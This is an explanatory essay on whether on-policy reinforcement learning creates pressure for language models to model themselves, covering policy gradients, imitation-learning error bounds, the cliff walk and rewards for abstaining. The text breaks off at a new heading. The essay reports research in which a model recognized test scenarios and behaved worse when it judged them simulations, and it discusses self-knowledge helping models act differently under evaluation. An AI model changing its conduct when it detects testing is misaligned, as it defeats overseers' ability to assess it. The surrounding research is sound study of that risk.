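# Why on-policy reinforcement learning might create pressure for self-modeling

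## Background: training on other people's text, training on one's own, and what a self-model is

On-policy reinforcement learning trains a language model on text that the model itself has just written. It comes late in the training of a modern model. Before that, the model learns from other people's text, first from a very large body of web pages, books and code, and then from a smaller set of example answers. Some researchers argue that the switch to self-written text favors a model that has a self-model, meaning information about its own behavior and limits, because this information helps it choose what to write next. Others reply that the training signal carries too little information to create a self-model, or that earlier training had already created one.

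### One token at a time

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. To produce an answer, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. For example, the correct answer to the prompt "47 × 86 =" is 4042, so a good model gives most of its probability to a token that begins that number. If the program draws a 3 instead, it adds the 3 to the text, and the model computes the probabilities of all later tokens from a text that contains the mistake. Apart from the formatting markers that chat products put around each speaker's turn, nothing in the input shows which tokens the model wrote.

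*DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems for language models, describes this in reinforcement learning terms, in which each token is an action and the resulting state is the previous text plus that token. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is low when the model is confident and puts nearly all the probability on one token, and high when many tokens are about equally likely.

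### Whose text, and what counts as an error

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads existing documents and predicts the next token at every position. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this penalty, so every token supplies its own correction. Even when the model would have guessed wrong, its next prediction starts from what the author wrote. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) concludes that a model in pretraining has no incentive to model the consequences of its outputs, because its outputs never become part of its inputs.

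A model at this stage does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which correctly completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006, then continues with executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same penalty to different documents. The model now imitates example responses to prompts, again token by token, and learns to answer a prompt instead of merely continuing it. Around the launch of ChatGPT, the standard recipe used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by humans. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them generated by strong models such as GPT-4o. "Other people's text" is now largely other models' text, but this makes no difference here because the model is still trained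 on what some other author would do.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a judge (often another model) has preferred one to the other. It trains the model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities it assigns to the preferred and the rejected response, relative to the same gap in a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Because the loss depends only on the gap, both probabilities can drop, and Lambert notes that they often do, with the rejected response's dropping further. The responses may or may not come from the model being trained. The Tülu 3 team included some responses from the model they were tuning. For Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers took preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, so the model in training had written neither.

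In reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt, writes a complete attempt (called an episode or rollout) without a correct text to copy, and then receives a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained to predict human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as an answer key for mathematics or a test suite for code. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) writes the usual RLVR score as 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise.

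A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means its probabilities over next tokens. Lambert's glossary separates two uses of "on-policy": a strict one, where the current version of the model generated the data, and a looser one common in work on preference tuning, where the data came from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The strict use is the one that matters for self-modeling, because only then does the text show the habits of the weights that training is about to change. Real systems approximate it, since developers commonly take one to four update steps on each batch of samples, and the batch is slightly out of date after the first step.

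### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning tries to raise J, the average score the model gets over all the attempts it might make. The rule for changing the weights is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ (R − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(tokenₜ | contextₜ) ]

π is the model, and π(tokenₜ | contextₜ) is the probability it gave to the token it sampled at position t, given everything before that position. ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to increase the quantity after it, which here makes the token more likely in that context. Σₜ adds up these directions over every token in the attempt. R is the attempt's score, and b, the baseline, is the level it is compared with. If R is above b, the update makes the whole attempt more likely, and if R is below b, less likely. E is an average over attempts sampled from the current model, which is what makes the method on-policy.

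*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) begins with J, the sum over all possible attempts of probability times score. No one can enumerate that sum, but the identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns its gradient into an average, which can be estimated by sampling. The probability of an attempt is the product of the model's token probabilities and the probabilities of whatever the environment contributed, such as the prompt or a tool's reply. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the weights, leaving only the terms for the model's own tokens. The model can therefore read and react to a search result in the middle of an episode, but the update does not train it to predict that result, whereas in pretraining every token is a target, whoever wrote it.

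If R − b is set to one and the samples are replaced with someone else's text, the formula becomes the SFT update. Reinforcement learning in this form imitates the model's own better attempts and pushes the model away from its worse ones. Every token in an attempt gets the same weight, R − b, so the slip in the third line counts as much as the sound work around it. When attempts are graded pass or fail, that weight is computed from a score that carries at most one bit.

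The baseline b is relevant to self-modeling because a sensible baseline is an estimate of how well the model will do. As long as b does not depend on the tokens the model goes on to sample, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible tokens always sum to one and so cannot all rise together. It does change how noisy the updates are. Suppose a model solves a certain multiplication one time in four. With b at zero, successes get a weight of 1 and failures get a weight of 0, so the model learns only from its successes. With b at 0.25, the model's own success rate on the prompt, a success gets 0.75 and a failure gets −0.25, so every attempt contributes to the update. The common algorithms differ in where they keep this estimate.

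Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, a copy of the model with a different output, to predict the remaining reward at each token, and uses this learned value function as the baseline. PPO also stops pushing a token's probability in the intended direction once it has moved more than a set fraction that way since the model sampled the token, which keeps any single update from going too far.

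The company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does not use the second network. The model attempts the same prompt several times, and the group's average score is the baseline. Each attempt's score minus that average, divided by the group's standard deviation, is the weight on every token in that attempt.

If every attempt in a GRPO group passes, or every attempt fails, all the distances are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing such groups before the update, which leaves only the prompts that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. But neither algorithm requires the model that writes the text to estimate its own success. PPO keeps that estimate in the other network, and GRPO gets it by counting how many attempts in the group pass.

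### Three things that "self-model" can mean

The policy gradient has no term for a self-model, so if one arises, it is because it helps increase reward. Researchers use the term "self-model" in different ways, and much of their disagreement comes from confusing three things that can exist separately. The example of a model that double-checks its long multiplications is enough to distinguish them.

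Suppose training has taught a model to redo any product of numbers longer than three digits. The habit is useful because the model makes mistakes on long products but rarely on short ones, and a more accurate model would have had less use for it. In that sense the behavior depends on the model's own reliability. But the trigger may be only the digit count. In that case the model also checks long products it always gets right, such as a million times a million, and nothing inside it tracks how likely a particular answer is to be wrong.

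A model with an internal representation of its reliability has more than a habit of checking. As it finishes a product, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a prediction) differ according to whether the product is likely to be wrong. Researchers look for this difference by training a small classifier to detect it from the activations. They then alter the activations to see whether the behavior changes, because a signal can be detectable without affecting behavior. G. and Lindsey found that activations in Llama models varied in an orderly way with the entropy of the coming prediction, but shifting them along that pattern while the model was reading its own text barely changed the entropy. Shifting them along a related pattern, for how surprising the latest token was, did change it. By analogy, a classifier might detect likely errors from our multiplier's activations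 even if the model never checks its work.

Neither the habit nor the internal signal guarantees that the model answers correctly when someone asks how often it gets five-digit products right. It may reply "almost always", because the text it learned from describes computers as good at arithmetic. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, report a case in which models mispredicted their own behavior. They inserted a short misleading statement into a school-level word problem whose answer is 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. When shown the edit in a separate query and asked whether it would change the final answer, both models said no.

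A model can also describe itself correctly without any internal information about its own abilities. If it has read that language models are bad at long multiplication, it can repeat this about itself without having any signal for doubtful products or ever checking one. Zeng and colleagues count an answer as successful self-modeling if it matches the model's behavior, whether it came from internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge about language models. Blandfort (2026) tried to tell these sources apart in *Strangers to Themselves*. Across nine behavioral evaluations, models' direct predictions of their own conduct barely correlated with what they did (r = +0.04). Showing them the exact test items raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.28. On this evidence, correct self-reports may well draw on general knowledge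 about AI assistants. Blandfort's evaluations covered conduct such as caving to pushback or misusing a tool, so the result might not hold for arithmetic.

A working definition of a self-model is information inside a model about its own behavior, abilities or state that it uses to act or to answer questions about itself. An internal signal that triggers the check clearly fits this definition, while the digit-count habit is a borderline case. A model's correct answer about itself qualifies only if it draws on information about that model in particular. Such answers are called reportable self-knowledge, to distinguish them from information that only shapes behavior.

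### The question and why it matters

The question is then whether training on a model's own samples rewards any of these three (behavior fitted to the model's reliability, an internal representation of that reliability, and correct answers about itself) more than imitation does. Training rewards one of them if a model that has it gets a better score, or a lower loss, than an otherwise equal model that lacks it, so that updates tend to strengthen it.

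Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in two ways: the model trains on its own text, and it learns from a score instead of a text to copy. Either can occur without the other. In DPO on Qwen's responses, a model learns from comparisons between responses it didn't write. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) describes supervised training in which the model answers a prompt, then answers a question about its own behavior, and learns from a label that the researchers derived from its current state. The paper reports that labels from before training became outdated in most domains, since training changed the behavior they described. If the pressure for self-modeling comes from reading one's own text, this kind of supervised training should produce it and DPO on another model's text should not. If it comes from the score, it should matter less who wrote the text.

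The answer matters for AI safety mainly because of testing. A test is informative only if the model behaves as it would elsewhere, and a model with more information about itself and its situation is better able to behave differently when tested. Evaluators often write the opening of a model's answer (a prefill) to see how the model continues. G. and Lindsey show that models can react differently to such text than to their own, which makes the results harder to interpret. They speculate that recognizing one's own output may be a building block for recognizing that one is being evaluated. Meanwhile, developers are doing more reinforcement learning. Tülu 3's verifiable-reward stage in 2024 was a small run on about 10,000 prompts. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek made reinforcement learning the main stage of its R1 recipe, and by Lambert's account the computing power used for this part of training has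 kept growing quickly since.

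## The case that a model acting on its own outputs gains from predicting itself

Whether a model gains from predicting itself depends on whether its own output comes back to it as input during training, which happens in reinforcement learning but not in pretraining. Researchers who expect self-modeling to follow from this reason roughly as follows:

1. In pretraining, the text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so a feature that tracks the effects of the model's own outputs cannot lower the loss.
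2. When a model trains on its own samples, each token it writes becomes part of the input for every later token.
3. The score arrives at the end and applies to the whole attempt. A token that leads the model into a later mistake therefore lowers the reward, even if the token itself was correct.
4. So the best token to write now depends on what this particular model is likely to write afterwards.
5. Features inside the network that anticipate the model's own continuation can therefore raise the score, and updates tend to strengthen whatever raises the score.

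A model can compute 47 × 86 by splitting 86 into 80 and 6 and adding 3760 + 282, or by rounding 47 up to 50 and subtracting 258 from 4300. Suppose textbooks use the two methods equally often, and the model gets the addition right 90% of the time and the subtraction 50% of the time. Training it to imitate the textbooks pushes it to use each method half the time, for an average score of 0.7. Always splitting would score 0.9. With a baseline of 0.7, the policy gradient gives attempts that start with the split an average weight of +0.2 and attempts that start with the rounding an average weight of −0.2. A model that was better at the subtraction than the addition would be pushed the opposite way by the same problem and answer key.

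Everything up to step 4 is close to a plain description of the training method. The dispute is over step 5, because the model in this example never needs an estimate of its own success rates. The updates reinforce whichever method succeeds more often, and they may leave only a preference for splitting in the weights. Predicting its own success would help the model when no fixed preference works, for instance if the safer method depended on the digits. A network that could tell from the digits how its next lines were likely to go would then choose well on products it had never tried. The argument shows that such a feature would be useful, but not that training finds it.

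Step 1 is easy to overstate. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, points out that pretraining does reward a model for looking ahead. Predicting the next move in a chess game is easier for a model that considers the replies to it. The computation at one token also feeds the predictions at later tokens, so training shapes early computation to be useful later on. But pretraining doesn't reward a model for steering toward text that is easier to predict. Suppose that in the training documents one word always precedes the same stock phrase, while its alternative precedes text that is hard to predict. Favoring the first word wouldn't make the model's later predictions any easier, because the documents contain the alternative just as often whatever the model does. The post calls pretraining "consequence-blind" for this reason.

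### The loop between acting and perceiving

The argument predates the current wave of reinforcement learning, and its early versions concerned a slower feedback loop. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, borrowed it from active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In this theory, a brain reduces the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses by improving its predictions and by acting to make the world fit them. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that a language model similarly learns to predict text and changes the world's text through its outputs, because people publish them, carry out plans the model wrote, and pick up its explanations. But the model doesn't perceive these effects, or perceives them only when a successor trains on newer data, so the loop between action and perception stays open. They expect it to close through continuous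 learning, fine-tuning, live internet access, and greater similarity between successive versions of a model.

They label the claim that a model's outputs act on the world "Confident, borderline obvious", the claim that the loop will close "Moderately confident", and the section on what follows "Speculative". In that last section, they predict that models become more self-aware as the loop becomes faster or "thicker in bits", meaning that more information flows through it. They reason that a system that influences its own surroundings has to work out which events it caused, and that many different systems facing this problem would plausibly develop a concept of self.

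*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) develops the post into a paper and defines a tighter loop more carefully. A loop is tighter if it runs on a shorter timescale, if successive models share more of their weights, and if the interaction makes up more of the training data. The paper mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback only in passing, as one of several minimal closed loops, since the model's actions there influence its reward. It focuses mainly on what happens after release, when conversations with users feed the next round of training. But by its three criteria, on-policy reinforcement learning is about as tight as a loop can get, because the text is at most a few updates old, comes from nearly the same weights, and makes up all of the training data. How much information the loop carries depends on what one counts, because the model reads thousands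 of its own tokens per attempt but may get only a single bit of score for them.

To explain why acting should help, Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person whose only sensory input is a stream from dozens of security cameras. To find themselves on the screens, the person could look for someone with their hair color or other known features, or they could wave a hand and see who waves. Waving works because the person knows they decided to wave, whereas a language model has no separate record of having chosen a token. Kulveit and colleagues note this limitation and compare it to a psychiatric condition in which people cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. The model can still compare the token that arrived with its own prediction, as in the surprise signal that G. and Lindsey found in Llama models. This is a weak cue, since a predictable sentence by someone else also produces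 little surprise.

G. and Lindsey start from the same missing feedback loop and add two other changes that follow pretraining. Developers usually train only on the assistant's side of the conversation, so the assistant stops being one character among many. They also select the model's outputs by criteria other than likelihood, such as success on a task. G. and Lindsey hypothesize that the model moves from simulating a character to "enaction", in which its internal states determine what the character will do and its outputs are actions that shape its later inputs. They expect such a model to recognize its own past text, to commit to plans even when several responses would be reasonable, and to spread its probabilities less widely while it is acting. The last expectation follows from sampling, because small chances of error compound over many tokens. If every token of a 100-token solution has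 a 1% chance of being a fatal slip, only 37% of attempts avoid one, and cutting that chance to 0.1% raises the figure to 90%. They found lower entropy on a model's own text, but it appeared after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, before any on-policy training, which fits poorly with an argument that begins with a model reading its own samples.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a post from July 2026, argues that predicting other people creates pressure for self-modeling. A chess player who has just left a piece undefended might move quickly and casually afterwards, because slowing down would alert the opponent. To do this, the player needs a model of how the opponent models them. The post claims that training on human preferences puts language models in a similar position, because satisfying users requires predicting what they want, including what they expect of the model, and this requires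 some representation of the model itself. It adds that in a closed loop, where outputs have consequences, an accurate predictor should learn to anticipate its own actions. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it, such as "I grab that glass of water". Next-token prediction during sampling fits this definition well, since a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.99 will almost certainly appear.

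The post illustrates this with experiments by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized that a scenario was artificial. It then avoided the bait if it thought the scenario was a trap, and was more willing to behave badly if it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation. This is evidence that the model represents what the experimenter intends. It is harder to tell whether the model also represents itself, because it could show the same pattern just by being good at reading test scenarios.

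The social version also applies to different cases from the closed-loop version. It applies when a person, or a reward model trained on people's preferences, judges the output. Training on 47 × 86 should create no social pressure, because an answer key has no expectations of the model, but the model's tokens still clearly become its later inputs. Conversely, DPO on another model's responses could reward modeling what users expect even though the model never reads its own text. The post's theory also doesn't involve reward. Its author holds that there is no reward function inside the model, "just prediction all the way down", and concedes that a mathematical version of the theory is still missing.

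### Compounding errors

Robotics researchers studied how a learner's actions affect its own inputs well before anyone applied the idea to language models. Suppose a program learns to steer a car by copying a human driver. The human keeps to the middle of the lane, so nearly all the training images show the road from there. When the program drifts a little, it gets a view it has rarely seen, steers worse, and drifts further.

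Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the learner's average chance per step of choosing differently from the expert, measured in the situations the expert gets into. Let T be the number of steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's total loss then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10, equivalent to ten completely bad steps out of a hundred. The worst case occurs when all the errors fall on the first step, because an average rate of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of error there, and that error can spoil all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly and each still ruins every later step, the expected number of bad steps is about 5.

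One example comes close to how language models learn. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a result by Kääriäinen for a sequence predictor that always sees the correct previous output during training but its own previous output in use. Its expected number of mistakes can be as high as

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

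which comes to 4.7 for the same ε and T. The formula describes a chain of yes-or-no outputs in which every slip flips all the outputs after it, until another slip flips them back.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first imitates recordings of the expert. It then acts by itself, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. These labeled situations join the dataset, the learner trains on all of it, and the cycle repeats. If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it gets into, and a single wrong action followed by expert play adds at most u to the total cost, the extra cost is at most uTε. If cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, and the bound for our numbers is 0.1 instead of 10. Ross and colleagues report that DAgger beat earlier methods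 at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

The hundredfold gap holds only if ε is the same in both cases, but a learner may well find its own situations harder than the expert's. It also requires u to be small, meaning that the expert could recover from the learner's mistake. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the episode even for the expert, u is about as large as T and the advantage disappears.

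Language model researchers call this problem exposure bias. It matters most in distillation, where developers train a small student model on text from a larger teacher. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives the same quadratic bound for a student that learned only from the teacher's text. According to *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026), several groups have responded with on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects text that the student writes. This method is essentially DAgger with the teacher as the expert.

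More recent theory has weakened the classical result. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the quadratic penalty comes partly from the older analysis measuring error by counting mismatches with the expert. If the learner instead minimizes the logarithmic loss used to pretrain language models, the number of demonstrations it needs need not grow with the length of the task. This holds if the total reward stays within a fixed range, the learner's capacity does not grow with the length (as when one network handles every step), and the network can represent the expert. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert. Small-scale text-generation tests gave mostly similar results, though they call those results "more nuanced".

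The last condition is doubtful for language models, which have to approximate everyone who has written on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a network cannot represent its target exactly, errors can again grow with length, even if the network can represent a good approximation. It also proves that this barrier applies to every training objective that adds up a loss token by token, including those used by methods like DAgger. Training a model on its own text therefore does not guarantee that its errors stop growing with length, and the 10 against 0.1 is a comparison of worst cases. That comparison is still a good reason to expect models to do better after practicing on their own text, which steps 2 and 3 assume.

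DAgger gives less support to the conclusion about self-modeling. Its dataset pairs situations with the expert's actions and doesn't record who caused each situation. A car that is half off the road needs the same steering whoever drove it there. The learner does learn skills that fit its own mistakes, since those mistakes decided what it practiced. That is behavior fitted to reliability, the weakest of the three senses of self-model, and it doesn't require the learner to represent its own error rate. The correct action in DAgger never depends on how good the learner is, and it could only do so if training no longer relied on the expert.

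### The cliff walk

Example 6.6 in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) is a small problem without an expert. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route goes up one row, along the edge of the cliff and down again, for a total reward of −13. The route along the top row takes 17 moves.

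While learning, the agent picks one of the four moves at random one time in ten, and otherwise picks the move it currently rates best. The textbook calls this 0.1 chance of a random move ε, which is unrelated to the ε used for the error rate in the imitation results. A quarter of random moves go down, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling from each square beside the cliff. If it walks past all ten squares, its chance of falling is more than one in five.

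The textbook compares two algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. Both keep a table of numbers Q(s, a), each estimating the total reward still to come after taking move a on square s. After every move, both adjust the entry toward the reward r they just received plus an estimate for the next square s′:

- Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]
- SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

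Here α sets the size of the adjustment. Q-learning uses the best entry for the next square, while SARSA uses the entry for a′, the move the agent actually makes next, even if that move is random. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the values of an agent that always makes its best move, although the agent that is acting sometimes moves at random. SARSA is on-policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), SARSA's estimates converge to the values of the policy that includes the random moves, and Q-learning's to the values of the optimal policy.

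Q-learning therefore learns the route along the edge, and regularly falls off. SARSA learns the longer route through the upper part of the grid. In the textbook's plot of reward per episode over 500 episodes, SARSA levels off at around −25 and Q-learning at around −50. Walking along the edge loses an expected 2.5 points per square to falls, or about 25 in total, while the top row takes only 4 extra moves. Others have reproduced the pattern, for example *Design of Artificial Intelligence Agents for Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) compares Q-learning agents whose chance of a random move is 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The agent that never moves at random finds the optimal route and keeps to it, and the others do worse the more often they move at random.

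This result supports step 4 better than DAgger does. The best route depends on which agent is taking it, and only the learner that trains on its own behavior finds the route that suits it. The result also applies to the policy gradient, because the scores the model learns from include the effects of its own slips.

The cliff walker's table of values comes close to the working definition of a self-model, because it holds some information about the agent's own behavior. The table is the agent's whole memory, with one entry for each move from each square. No entry records that the agent slips one time in ten, but the slip rate affects every entry, and a lower rate would make the squares by the edge worth more. However, this information can't be separated from the facts about the cliff. A low value might mean a clumsy agent near a less dangerous drop or a careful agent near a deadly one, and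 the table doesn't show which. If someone reduced the slip rate after training, the agent would also keep taking the detour until new experience had changed the values.

Suppose instead that the agent always makes its best move, but wind sometimes pushes it in a random direction. Q-learning would then also take the detour away from the cliff, because the wind is part of the environment it learns about. SARSA would learn much the same cautious route in both cases, since it responds to falls whatever their cause. On-policy learning therefore accounts for the agent's own randomness, but doesn't distinguish it from other hazards. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) reports that Expected SARSA, which averages over all the moves the agent might make next, also learns to avoid the cliff. Expected SARSA does use the agent's slip rate explicitly, but only because a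 programmer wrote it into the update rule.

So the cliff walk clearly shows behavior fitted to the agent's reliability. It shows an internal representation of that reliability only in a weak sense, and it does not show whether an agent can answer questions about itself, because the walker cannot answer questions. A language model could go further than the table and learn a general signal for "this continuation tends to go wrong," because it has to handle prompts it has never seen and the signal would save it from learning each case separately. A table of 48 squares cannot test whether large networks respond to this incentive that way.

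A language model can make its own sampling less random by concentrating its probabilities, whereas the walker's chance of slipping is fixed. *Reinforcement Learning and Video Games* (2019) notes that both algorithms can reach the optimal route if the random moves become rarer over time. Once an agent stops slipping, it no longer needs to plan for slips. Part of the pressure in steps 3 and 4 may therefore lower the model's entropy instead of teaching it about itself, which would fit G. and Lindsey's expectation that an acting model spreads its probabilities less widely. Lower entropy removes only the errors that come from sampling. A model that is sure of a wrong fact will repeat it whatever its entropy, so the case for learning one's limits has to rest on errors of that kind.

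### Machine-written text in the pretraining data

Step 1 assumes that pretraining text is unrelated to the model trained on it. This was nearly true of the first large language models, but the web now contains much chatbot output, and developers cannot filter out all of it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concedes that consequence-blindness partly breaks down on such data, and that the effect is unclear in theory and in practice. Kulveit and colleagues describe three feedback loops that can form after a model's release, of which training the next model on published outputs is the loosest.

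The incentive comes from the ordinary prediction loss. Suppose that at some point in a document a human writer would use a certain word 20% of the time, and an earlier chatbot would use it 90% of the time. If the chatbot wrote the document and the word appears, a model that has recognized the author has a loss of 0.11 on that word, while a model that predicts as if a human wrote it has a loss of 1.61. Recognizing the author lowers the loss on every such token, so the training signal is far more frequent than a single score at the end of an attempt. If the chatbot also has a similar architecture and similar training data to the model, the model's own tendencies are already a good guide to what the chatbot will write next. Reusing them is easier than modeling an unfamiliar writer, and this shortcut helps more often the more machine-written text the corpus contains.

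Most of this gain, however, doesn't require self-modeling. A model can learn to recognize a chatbot's style as it would a novelist's, and only the reuse of its own tendencies is related to self-modeling. The text also always comes from a different model, because a pretraining corpus can't contain the output of the weights still being trained on it. What the model learns about "itself" therefore describes its predecessors, including weaknesses it may no longer have. And because the text is fixed, the model learns to recognize machine writing without learning how its own outputs affect what follows.

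Developers add to this on purpose when they train new models on the answers and reasoning of older ones. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that such data teaches a new model what kind of entity it is, and that there is probably far more of it than any person has ever read by another person. If that is right, a model could start reinforcement learning with a detailed picture of an AI assistant, and later training would only need to connect that picture to the model's own behavior.

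There is little evidence that pretraining alone produces self-recognition. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* claims that larger models often notice that they are generating text, because sampled text drifts away from the training data and the model can detect the drift. A commenter on the post doubted this and asked for examples. Another replied that they had seen the same thing but were not allowed to share the outputs. G. and Lindsey tested whether the base version of Olmo 3, which has only been pretrained, has lower entropy on its own text, and found essentially no such effect.

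## The case that reward teaches a model where its knowledge ends

The loop between a model's outputs and its inputs matters most in long attempts, where an early token can spoil the later ones, but a different argument, about facts, applies even to one-word answers. The argument is that example answers can't reflect what a particular model knows, while a score on the model's own answer does. A model "knows" an answer here if it usually gives that answer when asked repeatedly. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument in a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2023, and Goldberg's essay *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) spelled it out the same month.

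### Answers written by someone else

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts absorbed from its training data, and fine-tuning to learning what to do with that graph. Suppose the fine-tuning data pair the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that already knows this fact learns only to answer correctly. But if the data also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off movie, and the pretraining text never mentioned it, the example answer, "Solo", is true but teaches the model to answer when it doesn't know.

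The SFT penalty has the same form in both cases. If the model gave "Solo" a probability of 0.02, the penalty is 3.9, and the update raises that probability. One such update may do little harm. But thousands of them share a pattern, a confident answer to a question the model can't answer, and the model may learn that pattern better than any individual fact.

A model can also know something that the writer it imitates does not. If the writer answers "I don't know", the model learns to withhold what it knows. Goldberg expected both errors when developers train one model on another's answers, since the two are likely to know different facts. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an earlier post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the same point about asking for information ("behavior cloning" means learning by imitation). A person who already knows something has no reason to ask about it, so a model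 that imitates this person asks just as rarely. It guesses what the person knew and acts with the person's confidence.

Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model has to answer from memory. If the task is to summarize a document in the prompt, the model has the same information as the person who wrote the example summary, so imitation works well.

Some readers of the essay objected that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so an example with an unfamiliar answer might teach the model the fact. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying the share of fine-tuning questions whose answers were new to the model. The model learned new facts much more slowly than facts consistent with what it knew, and as it eventually learned them, its tendency to make up answers rose linearly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced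 Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses that its fine-tuning data attached to unfamiliar questions. This supports Schulman's account, but it also suggests that attaching "I don't know" to those questions could remedy the problem without reinforcement learning.

### When answering pays

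In reinforcement learning the score goes to the model's own answer, so the same question can earn a high average score for one model and a low one for another. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −c, and "I don't know" 0. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. This is more than 0 only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and with c = 9, only when its chance of being right is above 0.9.

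Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half of its questions and a 0.2 chance on the other half. If it answers everything at c = 1, it is right 55% of the time and wrong 45% of the time, so it earns 0.1 per question. If it answers only the half it is good at, it earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on each of those questions and nothing on the rest, for an average of 0.4.

| Penalty c | Answering pays above | Always answer | Answer only the 0.9 questions | Never answer |
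|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.50 | 0 | 0 |

At c = 0, reward no longer creates pressure to abstain. The selective model does worse than the one that always answers, because a 0.2 chance of a point is better than none.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) shows how this works in GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same prompt. Consider a group of two attempts, one that makes up an answer and one that says "I don't know". If every response except a right answer gets the same reward, the two attempts tie and the update changes nothing. If the made-up answer scores −1 and the abstention scores 0, the abstention is above the group's average of −0.5, so the update makes abstaining more likely on that prompt and making up an answer less likely.

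This works only if the model sometimes says "I don't know". Goldberg notes that a model may never produce the phrase, which leaves nothing to reinforce, and suggests introducing it first through some supervised training. In Schulman's similar account, imitation teaches the model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so.

To apply the lesson to new questions, the network also needs a signal that differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Schulman said that language models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. His argument depends on this claim, because training with a single score per answer then only has to connect an existing signal to the words "I don't know", rather than create the signal as well.

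### Pass-or-fail grading rewards guessing

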